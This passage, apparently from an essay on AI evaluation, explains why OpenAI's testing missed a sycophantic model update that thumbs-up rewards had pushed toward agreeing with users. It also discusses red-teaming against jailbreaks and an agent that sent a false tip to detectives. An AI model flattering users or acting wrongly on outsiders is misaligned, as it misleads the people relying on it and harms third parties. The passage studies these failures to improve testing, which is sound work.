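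OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. Several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

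The faulty answers were probably in the trial data, but nobody had labeled them as faults. This is a better explanation here than a lack of smoothness, because the trial used requests from real users and so came close to meeting Jones and colleagues' assumption that testing and use share a distribution. People who enjoy flattery don't report it, just as users in the earlier case report harmful answers but never needless refusals. More test requests of the same kind would have produced more approving users.

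The full release added many people who objected. If one user in 100,000 complained publicly, a trial with 10,000 users would most likely produce no complaints, while 500 million users would produce about 5,000. OpenAI does not give the size of its trial, so these numbers are only illustrative.

### How much a harmless majority protects

Most users mean no harm, which is a good reason to expect a low average failure rate, provided that their requests resemble the tests. Five hundred attackers among 500 million users hardly affect the average. This reasoning applies to failures whose harm adds up one request at a time, such as wrong facts, broken code and bad translations. For these, a developer can reasonably test on a sample of recent traffic and fix the most common faults first.

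The average over requests matters much less when a single successful attack does the damage, as with instructions for a weapon or a jailbreak that its finder publishes. The risk then depends on the number of attackers, not their share of the traffic. Red-team testing addresses these failures better than any sample of ordinary requests, because the sample will contain few attacks or none.

High request volume can produce severe failures without any attacker. A service that handles a billion requests a day and fails badly on one in a billion has one bad failure a day on average. Agents make this more serious because a wrong action can affect people who never used the system, like the detectives who received the false tip. Sampling typical conversations or having a team look for jailbreaks is unlikely to test what an agent does with a form on a police website.

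Planning only for attackers can also miss problems that affect ordinary users. The safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI release in early 2025 dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and attackers had no reason to look for flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a release, and that it will sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback. Volunteers are likely to be frequent users, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that frequent Copilot users bring more complex and professional tasks than occasional users do. Such a trial could still miss people who open the chatbot a few times a year to ask about a divorce or a diagnosis.
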